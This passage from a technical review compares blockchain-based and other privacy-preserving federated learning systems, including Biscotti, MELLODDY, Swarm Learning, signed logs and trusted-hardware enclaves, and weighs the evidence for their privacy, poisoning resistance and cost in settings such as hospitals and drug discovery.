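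*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) combines noise, secure aggregation and a ledger in a network without an aggregator. Each participant adds noise that others committed to in advance, so it cannot choose the noise itself. A committee examines the noisy updates with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that accepts several updates, and signs commitments to the noise-free versions of those it accepts. A second committee sums the noise-free updates from secret shares. The sum and the new model go into the next block.

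The noise hides updates only from the first committee. Shayan and colleagues left the noise out of the sum to keep the model accurate, so the model has no differential privacy guarantee. They acknowledge that the sums reveal what a typical member of a class looks like. In a test on photographs of faces, an attack on the sums produced an average female face.

Biscotti also shows how privacy and poisoning checks conflict. Multi-Krum worked when the noise corresponded to ε = 2 or more, but lost its effectiveness at ε = 1 or below. Attackers with 30% of the stake would have a majority on a three-member committee about 22% of the time. Shayan and colleagues calculated that a committee of 26 would keep this below 1%.

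*Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge* (Calo and Lo, 2026) describes a system that uses neither noise nor encryption. Each participant trains an encoder, a network that turns pieces of an image into lists of numbers, and keeps it private. The participant then trains a small classifier on the encodings of only some of the pieces, and publishes it on the blockchain with one encoded example, the classifier's output and the correct label. The other participants check the output and rank all the classifiers on all the published examples.

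Calo and Lo argue that nobody can reconstruct the original image, because most of it is missing and the encoder is secret. However, they trained the encoder so that a second network could rebuild images from its output. They acknowledge that an attacker might recover the remaining pieces, which could be enough to reveal a tumour. In the best CIFAR-10 runs, participants also averaged part of their encoders, which makes the encoders less secret.

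*Split-n-Chain* (2025) gives each computer one layer of the network and uses a blockchain to help audit the computers' calculations. This hides most of the model from each participant, but a layer's outputs can still contain information about the data.

| System | Participants | Data | Accuracy | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscotti | 200, on 20 rented machines | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92%, similar to ordinary federated learning | 267 minutes instead of 21 |
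| Proof of Reasoning | 4 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 55–56%, compared with about 61% for one model trained on all the data | No blockchain timings |
| Proof of Reasoning | 4 | Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 82–90%, compared with 81–82% before the participants combined their models | No blockchain timings |
| Garg and colleagues' framework | 10, simulated | Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 31%, compared with 27% for ordinary federated learning | 0.011 seconds per block |

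### How good the evidence is

These experiments show that the parts can work together in software, but they show little about how a hospital system would perform. Biscotti's digit model has 7,850 parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 20-hospital design. In the X-ray test of Proof of Reasoning, three participants gained from combining their models and the fourth lost 0.3 percentage points.

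The privacy claims are even weaker. Proof of Reasoning gives no ε, and Biscotti's ε = 2 does not apply to the finished model. Sameera and colleagues reviewed work from 2018 to 2023 on privacy in blockchain-based federated learning and counted 19 papers that used differential privacy and 14 that used homomorphic encryption, but only two about privacy attacks on such systems.

Test blockchains can also be so small that they provide no security. Garg and colleagues used a proof-of-work puzzle that took 0.011 seconds to solve, so anyone could rewrite all 11 blocks in about an eighth of a second. They still gave the system a security score of 1.0, compared with 0.4 for ordinary federated learning, without explaining how they measured it.

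The heart disease study by Sharma and colleagues is better evidence about encryption because its four clients trained on real patient records over the public internet, but it did not use a ledger. *A Survey on Secure Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Kamble and Sarda, July 2026) still listed scalability, synchronisation and real-time processing among the field's critical challenges.

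### MELLODDY

MELLODDY was a much more realistic test, in which ten competing drug companies trained shared models from 2019 to 2022 to predict how molecules behave in laboratory experiments. The European Union and industry provided €18 million for the project, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022).

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, in which the companies trained the first part of the network together. Each company kept its final layer private because sharing it would have revealed what the company was testing for. The main data covered about 20 million compounds and 40,000 tests.

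A company's choice of compounds can reveal its business strategy, and membership inference on a single company's update was more than 90% accurate. The companies therefore hid their updates with pairwise masks, and added a secret mask that all ten knew but the server did not, so the server could not read the sum either. A company could still find out that another company had tested a certain compound, but not which company. If one company left, the others could identify its compounds by comparing the models before and after, so the researchers suggested legal rules that allow companies to join or leave only in groups.

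Oldenhof and colleagues rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much. They also didn't use proofs against poisoning. Instead, outside auditors and the companies' own experts checked the code, and the researchers argued that a company that poisoned the model would harm its own results most.

The masks kept the updates secret, and the ledger had a modest role. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) called it "blockchain light" and compared it to a bank statement that lists all activity. The underlying software, Substra, used Hyperledger Fabric. Its ledger held only non-sensitive metadata about members and training tasks, according to the Substra blog post *What's up, doc?*.

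All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. The typical classification model moved 4% closer to a perfect score. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives starting scores of 0.6 to 0.8, so a model at 0.70 would rise to about 0.71. The range of molecules the models could predict confidently grew by about 10%. In the third year, computing cost $1.19 million for 219 training and evaluation plans, or about $5,400 each.

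The benefits were also uneven. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes a former AstraZeneca scientist as saying, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies have applied lessons from MELLODDY in newer projects. Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives selected companies access to its models in return for training on their data, and five companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and similar drugs in the FAITE project. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY, now suggests that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish it.

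Substra no longer uses the ledger. Version 0.34.0 was the last to use *hlf-k8s*, its Fabric component, according to the component's project page. The developers archived that code in February 2024.

### Swarm Learning

Swarm Learning replaces the permanent aggregator with a member elected for each round. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2021, in a collaboration between German medical researchers and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A permissioned blockchain admits members, coordinates the rounds and elects the member that merges the parameters, which stay off the chain.

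The researchers tested it on more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays, divided among simulated sites. The shared models recognised leukaemia, tuberculosis and other diseases better than models trained at single sites. In 2022, Saldanha and colleagues used it to predict genetic features of bowel cancer from microscope images of samples from more than 5,000 patients. The results were about as good as those from pooled data.

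The original design protects parameters from outsiders but not from the member that merges them, which could attempt gradient inversion. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues mentioned differential privacy as a possible addition.

Researchers still use swarm learning, but not always with a blockchain. ODELIA, a European project on breast cancer scans, has developed MediSwarm, an open-source platform based on Nvidia's FLARE software. FLARE can pass the job of merging models from client to client without a ledger.

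### A signed log

Twenty licensed hospitals may not need a blockchain, because they know one another, have contracts and can go to court. A signed log with copies at every hospital could give them most of the same evidence.

1. Each hospital signs the hash of its update and sends it to whoever runs the log.
2. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root.
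3. The operator signs the root and sends it to every hospital with the new entries.
4. Each hospital recalculates the root, checks that its own entry is there and signs the root too.

Changing any entry changes the root. After 100 rounds the log would hold 2,000 updates, and the operator could prove that one of them is included by supplying 11 other hashes, or 352 bytes. Web browsers already rely on similar logs, called Certificate Transparency logs, to expose fraudulent website certificates.

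If a dishonest operator showed different logs to different hospitals, the signatures in step 4 would not match. Every hospital in the 20-hospital design must help decrypt the sum, so each can refuse until it has seen 20 signatures on the same root. The hospitals can therefore agree on the list of updates without a consensus protocol. Signing and checking add negligible work. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), which presents a system for auditing private machine learning, several computers took at most 0.3 seconds to produce a joint signature over a wide-area network, and checking it took a millisecond.

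The operator could still reject an entry, and one absent hospital would stop the round. A blockchain is more useful when the members cannot agree on an operator, when there are too many of them for everyone to sign, or when a contract must hold deposits that no single party should control.

A permissioned ledger does not automatically remove the need to trust an operator. According to Hyperledger Fabric's *v3.0.0 Release Notes* (2024), the service that puts transactions in order tolerated only crashes in earlier versions. Version 3.0.0 introduced one that tolerates malicious operators, as long as they are fewer than a third. By the end of 2025, Fabric was "largely in maintenance mode", according to LF Decentralized Trust's *2025 Q4 Hyperledger Fabric* (2025). This is a concern for a system that has to keep medical records for decades.

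Hospitals that trust one another not to poison the model could also leave out the size proofs and replace threshold encryption with pairwise masks. They would use clipping, shared noise and a signed log, and each would upload about 50 MB per round instead of 3.4 GB. Apart from the noise, this is close to what MELLODDY did.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that depends on the processor's manufacturer. A hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the consortium approved, and only then sends its update, encrypted for the enclave. This check is called remote attestation.

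An enclave computes on decrypted data at close to normal speed, so it could replace the threshold encryption and the size proofs. It could clip updates, take a median to resist poisoning and add the noise in one place, without showing anyone the individual updates. It would also avoid having to check updates while they are encrypted, which is what makes the cryptographic version slow. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

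Attacks published in autumn 2025 show why physical access matters. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and defeats protections made by Intel and AMD. TEE.fail, from a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, works on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the attackers could recognise repeated values, and they extracted keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can run any program on an unprotected computer and convince hospitals that it is the approved program running in an enclave.

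Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these outside what their products are meant to prevent. This exclusion may be acceptable if the machine is in a guarded data centre whose operator the hospitals trust, but it is inadequate if they want protection from the operator.

Google has moved some of its federated work to enclaves. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data with rules for its use. A key service, itself in an enclave, releases the decryption keys only to programs that the rules allow. The service also counts each use of the data, so that the operator cannot average the noise away by repeating a calculation. Outsiders can inspect the approved programs, whose hashes appear in a public append-only log. In 2025, Google announced that it was using this approach to find new words for Gboard.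 Users no longer have to take Google's word that its server adds the noise, but they have to trust the hardware, which runs in buildings that Google controls.
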